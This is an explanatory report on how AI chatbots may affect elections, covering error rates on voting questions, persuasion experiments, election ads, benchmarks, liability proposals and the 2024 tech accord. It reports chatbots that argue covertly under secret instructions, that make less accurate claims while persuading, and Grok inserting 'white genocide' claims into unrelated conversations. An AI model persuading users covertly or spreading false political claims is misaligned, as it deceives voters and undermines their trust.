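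Those 3,000 people are harmed whoever wins. The effect on the result is much smaller, because most of the lost votes cancel out. If 55% would have gone to one party and 45% to the other, the parties lose 1,650 and 1,350 votes, a net change of 300. In general:

**net change = V × q × m × a × (2p − 1)**

- **V** is the number of people who intend to vote.
- **q** is the share who ask a chatbot how to vote.
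- **m** is the share of answers that could mislead them.
- **a** is the share of misled voters who lose their vote as a result.
- **p** is the share of the lost votes that would have gone to the party that loses more of them.

| Invented case | q | m | a | Votes lost | Split | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 12% | 5% | 3,000 | 55–45 | 300 |
| Fewer people ask, and answers are better | 3.2% | 6% | 5% | 480 | 55–45 | 48 |
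| More people ask, and more act on errors | 40% | 12% | 10% | 24,000 | 55–45 | 2,400 |
| The error mostly affects one party's voters | 10% | 12% | 5% | 3,000 | 80–20 | 1,800 |
| Heavy use and a one-sided error | 40% | 12% | 10% | 24,000 | 80–20 | 14,400 |

The low figure for use comes from Pew's October survey. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report, 40% of that 8% asked about registration, polling places or postal voting, which is 3.2% of all adults. The high figure, about 40% of voters, comes from a survey by American political consultants described in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. It counts people who had received election details through an AI search summary, including those who never opened a chatbot. Many of those details would have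 been unrelated to voting procedure, so 40% is close to an upper limit.

In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. Only the first two cases in the table fall below that margin, but statewide results that close are very rare. The last case would change the margin by about 0.3 percentage points, which could decide a few more races.

How errors are distributed among voters matters as much as how many there are. Spanish speakers got worse answers than English speakers in several audits, and errors about postal ballots affect only people who vote by post. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) found that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan to ask chatbots for political information. None of these groups divides evenly between the parties.

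The weakest input is the 5%, which audits don't measure. The example also leaves out people whom chatbots help to vote. At the starting point, 440,000 people get answers that don't mislead them. If those answers led just 0.7% of them to vote when they otherwise wouldn't have, turnout would rise overall. That is plausible but unproven. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. People who used a non-partisan chatbot reported higher intentions to vote, but many people who intend to vote never do.

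### How persuasive are chatbots that try to persuade?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of chatbot persuasion, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then talked for an average of nine minutes with a model meant to change their minds, and rated the statement again.

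The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Personal information about the user, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Each additional factual claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Unfortunately, the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims:

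| What the researchers compared | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 with GPT-4o from August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Instruction to use facts with other instructions | +2.3 points (basic instruction, all models) | −16 points (March GPT-4o) |
| Open models with and without a second model choosing the most persuasive reply | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
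| Open models with and without training on persuasive conversations | No significant change | +4.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B told to invent information, or told to use facts | No significant change | −2.5 points |

The last row suggests that the false claims did not cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but convinced no more people. Across all the tests, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, pushing a model to produce more evidence makes that evidence less accurate. If so, improving accuracy would make such conversations more honest but no less persuasive.

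In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates during real campaigns. They randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk for three to five rounds with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the 2024 US presidential race, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved roughly ten points. These effects were larger than those usually found for television-style adverts, and about a third of the shift remained more than a month later.

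The models were less accurate when they argued for candidates on the political right, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" in this way. The candidate who had more false claims made on their behalf didn't necessarily gain more support.

Chatbots may also now be more persuasive than experts, at least in writing, as the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) indicates. But all of these experiments guaranteed that the persuasive conversation would take place. Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the model would try to persuade them.

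### Does persuasion work in ordinary use?

A model can shift people's opinions without being instructed to. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read either GPT-4o's or Wikipedia's summaries of events from 20th-century American history, including a large labour strike and student protests. The experiment had 1,912 participants, according to Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe*. Those who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries expressed more liberal views afterwards than those who read Wikipedia's. The GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate, so fact-checking would not have caught the slant. The experiment covered only a few historical events and one model, now old, and it measured opinions rather than votes.

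The best evidence on deliberate persuasion in everyday use comes from a field experiment in the summer of 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the service for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks:

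- **The stealth group** used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- **The control group** used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- **The single-conversation group** also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

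The stealth chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36. To make these figures easier to interpret, Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of the stealth chatbot's arguments changed the vote by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation changed it by 21.

The margin of error on the smaller figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to decide a close referendum. Results on the more sensitive opinion scale make a large effect unlikely. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If about 40% of that effect lasted a month, as in Hackenburg's study, it would still be roughly four times the stealth effect.

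The result was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then put an economic news story and suggested questions about money on everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of its conversations.

Rarity only partly explained the weak effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that the argument moved people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The messages were probably too short. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. When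 the researchers instead paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

The stealth group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, and were less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users would then detect the persuasion more easily. In May 2025, Musk's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon reported it.

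A determined company might sway people more than the chatbot in this experiment did, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not retrain the model or give it biased sources. But they also made persuasion easier than usual by choosing a subject on which few Americans have firm views and paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The results are therefore weak evidence of how chatbots would affect views of a candidate in a high-profile race, where the researchers would expect even smaller effects.

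### How often do voters ask chatbots about politics?

A chatbot has more opportunity to persuade people who bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which 0.51% concerned elections or voting and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. According to Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026), Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that political questions made up between 5% and 18% of queries in collections from Grok and ChatGPT. People asked for facts much more often than for judgements. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that seeking information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages.

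A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. If someone has 200 conversations with a chatbot and asks about the election in one of them, only 0.5% of their conversations are about the election. Pew found that 15% of chatbot users were looking for information about the midterms. Two-fifths of them wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, which works out at 3.2% of all adults, or about 8 million people.

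In the invented state, 3.2% of voters is 160,000 people. If all the chatbots favoured the same candidate and 2% of those people switched to that candidate, 3,200 votes would move. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 6,400. That is more than 20 times the 300 votes in the example about wrong instructions, so persuasion could matter more than wrong deadlines even if few people ask for advice.

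But this requires the chatbots to push voters in the same direction. In NPR's New York experiment, the chatbots suggested candidates to both liberal and conservative voters. Advice that follows a voter's existing politics mostly reinforces choices she would have made anyway.

### What do people learn from chatbots?

The comparison with search is more reassuring. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues using either a chatbot or internet search. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, to about the same extent. In the institute's survey of 2,499 people, 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice in the week before Britain's 2024 general election. If the trials reflect what those voters did, switching from search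 to chatbots probably did not leave them with more false beliefs. The result may not hold for breaking news or obscure local subjects, on which chatbots do worse.

A chatbot can also warn people about falsehoods before they meet them, which researchers call prebunking. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this with 5,432 registered voters in the last two weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Some participants got material written by GPT-4o that rebutted rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls. Others got material on a neutral subject, such as making a plan to vote. About 90% of participants received their material in a conversation with a chatbot, and the rest received it as an article. Everyone then read real articles that promoted the rumours.

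On a scale from 0 to 10, people who received the warning agreed with the rumours 0.32 points less than those who did not. When the researchers interviewed them again after the election, the difference was 0.20 points. Agreement with rumours the material did not cover also fell, by nearly half a point, and most of that effect remained at the second interview. The article reduced belief about as much as the chatbot did, though too few people received the article to rule out a small difference.

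The effect on trust in the election was smaller and did not clearly last. Participants' confidence that officials would count the national vote accurately initially rose by 0.16 points, but after the election the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Donald Trump's victory had a much larger effect, shifting Republicans' confidence relative to other voters' by about a point. Unlike the dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, this test took place during a national campaign, when many other things influenced what people believed. Even people's general trust in the election barely changed with their views on the rumours, which illustrates why a change in belief is poor evidence of a change in votes.

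### Were the fears about 2024 overstated?

Before the 2024 US presidential election, experts warned that generative AI could flood voters with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of things that never happened. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the election "was supposed to be the 'first AI election'". Fewer deepfakes appeared than many had expected.

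In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. Half were not intended to deceive. Some campaigns, for instance, used AI to translate speeches or improve their own material. For the deceptive half, they estimated that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. They concluded that the demand for political misinformation mattered more than the technology that produced it.

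In *Don't panic (yet)*, Simon and Altay argued more broadly that voters' choices depend heavily on party loyalty, personal circumstances and events, so a new way of producing messages can do little to change them. Research on older campaign methods supports this view. Joshua Kalla, who worked on the stealth experiment, had previously helped to analyse 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found minimal persuasive effects. In September 2026, Simon accepted that AI was a "worryingly-good persuader" but still advised against panic.

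The 2024 elections may be a poor guide to later ones because far more people now use chatbots. Kapoor and Narayanan's review would also have missed a wrong deadline that a chatbot gave someone in a private conversation, because it covered only public content that journalists had found.

Another reply is that researchers could easily miss effects that matter in a close race. Suppose chatbots reduce turnout from 60% to 59.94%, about the same fall as in the starting example. An experiment would need roughly 10 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The fall would be ten times as large among people who ask chatbots how to vote, but an experiment on them alone would still need about 100,000 in each group. No persuasion experiment described here comes close to that size.

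An effect too small to detect could change only a very close result, so the possibility of such effects offers little support for the idea that AI is deciding elections generally. The sceptics have the stronger case about 2024, but their case is weaker as a forecast because it depends partly on how many people consult chatbots and how persuasive those chatbots are, and both have increased.

### The 2026 midterms

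The clearest change in 2026 was in advertising. Deck (2026) reports that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 figure was only about $50,000. According to Xinhua, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks these ads, described an earlier count as "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect.

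Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the adverts, and Republicans then suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the most frequently deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. These results suggest that AI adverts did not give Republicans an overwhelming advantage, but they don't show that the adverts had no effect. Without them, Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if the adverts put voters off. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI.

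Adverts are also a poor guide to chatbots, which reach voters in private and usually answer questions the voters have chosen. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that most models' answers about who could vote, and about the time, place and manner of voting, were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, according to Bode and Groome's account of a meeting of election researchers just before the vote. That implies an error rate of 5% to 8%, compared with 12% in the starting example. With the other inputs unchanged, wrong instructions would result in 1,250 to 2,000 lost votes in the invented state and change the margin by 125 to 200.

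Campaigns are already trying to influence what chatbots tell voters. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a service called CampSight that tracks how language models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources the models cite most often. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told *The Atlantic*. If campaigns succeed, chatbots could repeat one side's claims to people who asked a neutral question. The stealth experiment did not test this kind of influence.

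## Why do outside experts doubt that developers' own fixes are enough?

Critics doubt that AI companies will fix the right errors without outside pressure, and that anyone else could tell whether they had. Few critics want developers to stop their own work on the problem. The best argument for developer-led mitigation, which means measures that an AI company designs, applies and assesses itself, is that a developer can retrain a chatbot to make it harder for campaigns to steer, which an auditor, a teacher or an election official can't do.

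### What only developers can do

Full Fact and States United can publicly report the errors they find, but only the developer can change the model. That change reaches everyone who uses the new version, including people who never read a warning or open a link. Models have become more accurate, according to independent tests such as AA-Omniscience.

Developers also admit to some failures. In its summary of research by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI describes hallucination as "stubbornly hard to fully solve". Alongside favourable results for its August 2026 models, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. Companies also sometimes hand part of the work to outsiders, as OpenAI did when it took voting information from Democracy Works.

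All this shows that any remedy has to work through the developers. Whether they have enough reason to act is another matter.

### Who pays for a mistake?

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Oxford researchers Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) attribute the problem largely to incentives. Companies want models to be truthful, but also helpful, efficient, profitable and popular. The people who rate answers during training tend to prefer answers that are assertive and that match what they already believe. A chatbot that often admits ignorance may therefore lose users to one that guesses, and it also ranks lower on most leaderboards.

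The company also loses little when a guess is wrong. US courts have repeatedly refused to hold publishers liable for careless misstatements, as Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley show in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). In a 1991 case they cite, two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. Some courts have ruled the other way when the error concerned a verifiable fact, and judges might not treat a chatbot like a book.

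Suppose a fix would cost a company $10 million a year and save its users $50 million. If the company bears 5% of users' losses, through lawsuits, refunds and cancelled subscriptions, the fix saves it only $2.5 million, so the company would lose money by making it. The fix becomes profitable only if the company bears more than 20% of the losses.

Customers react only to errors they notice, which limits how much the fear of losing them can push developers to improve accuracy. Developers can point to Pew's survey as evidence that inaccuracy drives customers away, since many of the non-users surveyed distrust chatbots' accuracy. But in the small study of medical answers described earlier, doctors could tell the chatbots apart and laypeople couldn't. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's error may never make the connection, and OpenAI's collection of user-flagged failures contains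 only mistakes that somebody caught.

OpenAI's smaller August model, Luna, improved about twice as much on difficult medical, legal and financial questions as on user-flagged ones. If companies responded only to complaints, they should make the most progress on the errors that users report. The incentive argument is a good reason to expect too little spending on accuracy, but it doesn't show that companies neglect serious errors, and this result suggests that at least one of them doesn't.

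### Who chooses the test?

In its annual report, Full Fact (2026) points out that no independent body systematically checks chatbots on the public's behalf. It considers Google DeepMind's FACTS, OpenAI's SimpleQA and the academic TruthfulQA useful but objects to such benchmarks on five grounds:

- The people who make them may have conflicts of interest, or lack fact-checkers' experience with real claims.
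- They measure narrow technical qualities.
- They record one moment, so they miss a model that gets worse after an update.
- They rarely include contested or politically sensitive claims.
- Non-specialists often can't examine the methods.

These objections apply to some benchmarks more than others. TruthfulQA, for instance, consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Full Fact also has interests of its own, since it is building a rival benchmark and recently lost its funding from Google.

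Its complaint about self-assessment is still fair. A company decides which prompts to use, which older model to compare with and when to publish, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's changing figures showed how little outsiders may learn about the test. OpenAI warns that its safety scores generally can't be compared with those in earlier reports, because its test sets and graders change. It has good reason to replace tests that have become too easy, but as a result nobody outside the company can track a single error rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

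Outsiders also lack data on ordinary use. Google and OpenAI both responded to NPR's findings by saying that the test questions were unlike ordinary use. They may be right, but only the companies have the records needed to check. Readers also have to trust OpenAI's account of how the model performed outside the test that produced the bad published self-harm score. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and that it would investigate the discrepancy.

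Companies can reasonably refuse to publish private conversations, but privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold aggregate figures. Anthropic, for example, has already published the share of Claude conversations in which people asked whom to vote for.

Some executives now accept outside checks in principle. Full Fact reports that the chief executive of Microsoft AI told the BBC there was broad agreement on independent auditors who have access to companies' systems but don't work for them.

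One of the fullest accounts of what such auditors should measure comes from inside the industry. All 13 authors of *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) worked at Google DeepMind. They argue that testing a model alone can't establish whether it is safe, because the harm depends on who uses it and in what setting. They therefore divide evaluation into three layers, with misinformation as their main example:

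| Layer | Question about misinformation | Who is best placed to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model produce false statements? | The model's developer | OpenAI's August accuracy tests |
| Human interaction | Does the output mislead the people who use it? | The company that builds the product | The Oxford medical trial, though outsiders ran it |
| Systemic impact | What happens to public knowledge and trust? | Governments and other outside bodies | The study of Stack Overflow |

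Capability tests measure the error rate in the earlier formula, and tests of human interaction measure uptake. The systemic layer covers damage to shared knowledge, which the formula captures poorly.

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capability, and few examined users or society. Developers' launch reports probably contributed to this, because they also concentrated on capability. OpenAI's account of factual errors in its August models still covers only the models' answers, not whether users believed the wrong ones. Google's clinic study, in which a chatbot took real patients' histories, is a welcome exception.

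Weidinger and colleagues also want companies to separate the tests they use to improve a model from those that reassure the public. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They propose that different people run the public tests and keep the contents from the developers. OpenAI's July results show why this might matter, since Sol improved mainly on errors that users had already reported.

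A developer could object that it can't fix faults it isn't allowed to see. Artificial Analysis has found a workable compromise by publishing some AA-Omniscience questions and keeping the rest secret.

### What accuracy leaves undecided

An independent tester still has to decide what a good answer is. Developers can train models on carefully chosen text and on questions designed to draw out mistakes, and can reward true and suitably cautious claims. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that it is often hard to establish whether a statement is true, because it is vague or subjective or experts disagree. A registration deadline has one correct date, but whether crime is rising depends on which crimes, years and source are used, and whoever writes the answer key has to choose them.

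Full Fact describes AI search summaries as "powerful editorial layers" that determine which sources and viewpoints people see, and says companies explain little about how they make those choices. Developers can point to citations and to their published rules about reliable evidence, but citations show which pages a chatbot used, not why it left out others.

An accurate answer can also leave out what the reader most needs. In *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, Ruani, who studies health misinformation at University College London, discusses the man who poisoned himself with bromide. She writes that when his doctors asked ChatGPT themselves, it again suggested bromide without warning that it was toxic. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, so a check of that claim alone might find nothing wrong. Ruani has designed a system that scores answers on 36 points covering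 inaccuracy, incompleteness, deceptiveness and potential harm to health.

OpenAI's HealthBench tests can also penalise omissions, which partly answers her. But longer answers tend to satisfy more of the criteria, so on HealthBench Professional OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Sol's answers in August averaged 2,894 characters, which reduced its score from 56.6 to 54.0. The deduction sensibly discourages padding, but it involves a judgement about how much extra text is worth reading. A doctor worried about a missing warning might judge differently from a company that wants quick, readable replies.

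Official sources create a harder problem because a government can take pages down. It can also publish false claims itself, which is what worried Lawrence Norden. If the answers used in accuracy training come from official pages, the training rewards a model for repeating the agency's errors. Someone has to decide when a court ruling or an archived page should outrank the current official site. Using data from Democracy Works moves part of that decision outside OpenAI, but Democracy Works also compiles its information with officials.

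This argument is much weaker for everyday questions. Current law provides a clear correction for most of the errors that ISD found in voting answers, such as the old Arizona deadline. Developers could fix many of them without first agreeing on a theory of truth.

### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues want the law to supply the missing incentive. They are more concerned with answers that are plausible, confident and slightly wrong than with obvious hallucinations. They call such answers "careless speech" and regard them as a distinct kind of harm.

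They define an answer as careless if it responds to a factual question, appears authoritative and has at least one of seven faults. It may contain errors, rely on one school of thought, omit vital context, give no sign of uncertainty or lack references. It may also cite references unconnected to the text or summarise its references wrongly. Careless speech differs from disinformation because nobody intends to deceive. It also differs from what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", speech by someone indifferent to the truth, because developers train models towards truth to some extent.

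Each careless answer does little damage, but Wachter and colleagues fear that the damage will accumulate as majority views crowd out minority ones, later models are trained on earlier models' mistakes, and people lose the habit of testing claims. They compare this to environmental damage, where no one person can easily prove a loss.

Outside experts doubt that technical fixes can solve the problem. Removing every error before release would require a complete and widely accepted body of knowledge to check answers against, which doesn't exist. Training on human feedback works best for simple facts and worst for questions with several defensible answers.

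In their view, European law leaves a gap. They found duties to be truthful in fields such as science and education, but none that clearly covers a general-purpose chatbot. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but that doesn't help them judge whether its answers are true. Product liability rules cover losses from injury, damaged property or lost data, so they don't cover someone who has only been misinformed.

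The most promising precedent they found is a German case about Google's autocomplete function. When people typed a businessman's name, Google suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology", though he had no link to either. He lost twice, but in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the suggestions infringed his rights. Google argued, in effect, that the suggestions were drawn from other users' searches. The court held that users would still expect them to have some connection with the man. The precedent is limited because it concerned damage to a reputation and required Google to act only once it knew of the problem.

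Wachter and colleagues propose a broader duty to minimise careless speech. Companies would have to draw on more varied sources, report publicly on how they align models with the truth, and involve the public in contentious decisions. According to a University of Oxford summary (2024), companies would also disclose their training data and their models' limitations, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into answers. The researchers regard OpenAI's grants for public input into its models' rules as a step in the right direction, but they don't want the company to oversee the process alone.

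Some of their technical premises are out of date. For example, they wrote in 2024 that models have no internal conception of confidence, but later research found that a model's internal activity carries some information about whether its answer is right. They may also expect too much of confidence scores, since such labels did little to change people's judgements in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. Their broader diagnosis has held up better. In HalluHard, models with web search still often cited real papers that didn't support the models' claims.

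The definition is too broad to be a basis for fines. The researchers give the year of President Kennedy's assassination as an example of a factual question, but a chatbot that correctly answers "1963" could count as careless if it gives no reference. They accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless. A company could comply much more easily with a duty to publish error rates and explain its choice of sources than with a duty never to be careless.

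A more serious worry is who would judge the truth. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues support standards of truthfulness for AI, partly because early standards would set precedents. But they warn that political interests could capture the bodies that apply these standards, which could lead to censorship and propaganda. Wachter and colleagues reply that no single public or private body should be the arbiter, and that the duty they propose concerns how people investigate and justify claims, not which claims are true. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a regulator that requires "representative" sources still has to decide which minority views to include.

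The proposal would also face legal obstacles in the United States. At an expert discussion described in *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), participants generally preferred rules for specific sectors and risks to a broad duty of truthfulness. Rules that dictate how to identify misinformation would probably be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Others think existing law is adequate, at least for some errors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that defamation law needs no new rules for chatbots, because liability depends on a culpable person publishing a damaging falsehood, whether or not a human wrote it. That could help someone whom a chatbot falsely describes as a murderer, but not a voter given the wrong registration deadline, since a false date damages nobody's reputation.

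Wachter and colleagues are therefore right that there is a gap, but their proposal for filling it is less convincing. A narrower duty that applied only to answers about health or voting would cover fewer of the slow, shared harms that worry them, but a regulator could at least test whether companies had complied.

### One company at a time

Even an excellent fix applies only to the products of the company that makes it. OpenAI's agreement with Democracy Works doesn't help people who ask Copilot or Meta's assistant how to vote. It may put pressure on rivals to follow, but until they do, the quality of the answer a voter gets depends on which app she uses.

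A company's fixes don't reach all of its users at once. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, people using GPT-5.6 through its Codex and ChatGPT Work products stayed on the older versions. Subscribers and free users also got different models, which improved accuracy by different amounts.

Open models are even harder to fix because anyone can download them and build a product. Wachter and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 came with no warning about accuracy. Meta referred developers to a guide to responsible use and a policy that banned deliberate deception but didn't cover honest mistakes. Meta can't correct copies that other people are already running, even if it releases a better model later.

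Smaller countries and languages are at a further disadvantage because much of the cost of checking information is fixed. Suppose compiling and verifying a country's voting rules costs $2 million a year. That is two cents per user for 100 million users, but $10 per user for 200,000. The real difference may be smaller, since a small country with one election authority has fewer rules to track than the 50 American states. Even so, a company that ranks its projects by how many people they help will tend to start with the large markets.

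Developers can fairly reply that general improvements to models may narrow the gap between languages without special attention to each one. In ISD's test, the best model, GPT-5.5, also had the smallest gap between English and Spanish. But better models still can't use local pages that don't exist or that their searches miss, as often happened with Hindi news in the Stanford test.

### The 2024 election accord

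A shared promise could, in principle, overcome some of this unevenness. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, major technology companies agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against AI that disrupts elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). Twenty companies announced the accord, and the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* puts the eventual number at 27. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

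The signatories made eight commitments. They would develop tools to trace AI-made content, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive material on their platforms and respond to it. They would also share methods with one another, publish their policies, consult outside experts and educate the public.

The accord targeted AI-generated images, video and audio that could deceive voters, according to *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (Bond, 2024). It had little to do with the errors that chatbots make when voters ask honest questions, so a company could keep every promise about deepfakes while its chatbot gave out old registration deadlines.

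Critics immediately objected that the commitments were voluntary. The campaign group Free Press argued in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* that "you can't simply tech around this problem" and called for human review, labelling and enforcement. The Brennan Center thought the commitments addressed some real concerns but were "entirely unenforceable".

A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed how well the companies had shown that they kept their pledges. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. About 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half contributed to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Six responded every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research,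 Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of just over five of the eight commitments (66.4%). Many replies were vague. X, for example, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group but didn't say what it had contributed.

The 66.4% measures reporting, not compliance. A company that did good work but never replied would score badly. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the reviewers accepted companies' written claims as truthful without independently verifying them, so a company that exaggerated could score well. The reviewers also used each company's best rating from the three opportunities and excused firms from commitments that didn't suit their products,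 so the ratings were, if anything, generous.

Nobody can say how much the accord helped protect elections, because it set no common measures of progress and gave outsiders no right to check the companies' work. Its defenders still have a reasonable case. The accord brought competitors together within months, which legislation rarely does, and several large companies reported substantial work. Even the Brennan Center called it a positive step and found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed a major election.

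Voluntary measures are also easy to withdraw, because the company alone decides whether to keep them. The reviewers singled out Google's reply to Warner as a strong example, partly because it included a €25 million contribution to fact-checking. Full Fact reports that Google has since declined to renew its support for two funds for fact-checking and related work, to which it had given about £38 million since 2013. In June 2025 Google also began removing the labels that showed fact-checkers' verdicts in search results, saying that few people used them. It had earlier reported showing such fact checks more than 120 million times in six months in the EU alone. Both statements could be true, because Google handles billions of searches a day.

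## What can courts, regulators and others do?

Unlike a voluntary pledge, a court order is binding. In the earlier invented example, a company that bore 5% of its users' losses had no financial reason to pay for a fix that would have saved users five times what it cost. Lawsuits and fines can make a company bear more of those losses. They lower the error rate only indirectly, by making errors more expensive for the developer, and only where somebody can bring a case or a regulator has the power to act.

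### Lawsuits over false answers

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying after his grandmother's death in 2022, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, but the airline's staff later told him he couldn't. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity (Law360, *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt (Rivers, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay him $650.88 (CTV News, *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*).

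The ruling helps customers but doesn't reach far beyond them. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling him something, and that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. A voter who gets an outdated deadline from a free chatbot hasn't bought anything and has no refund to claim.

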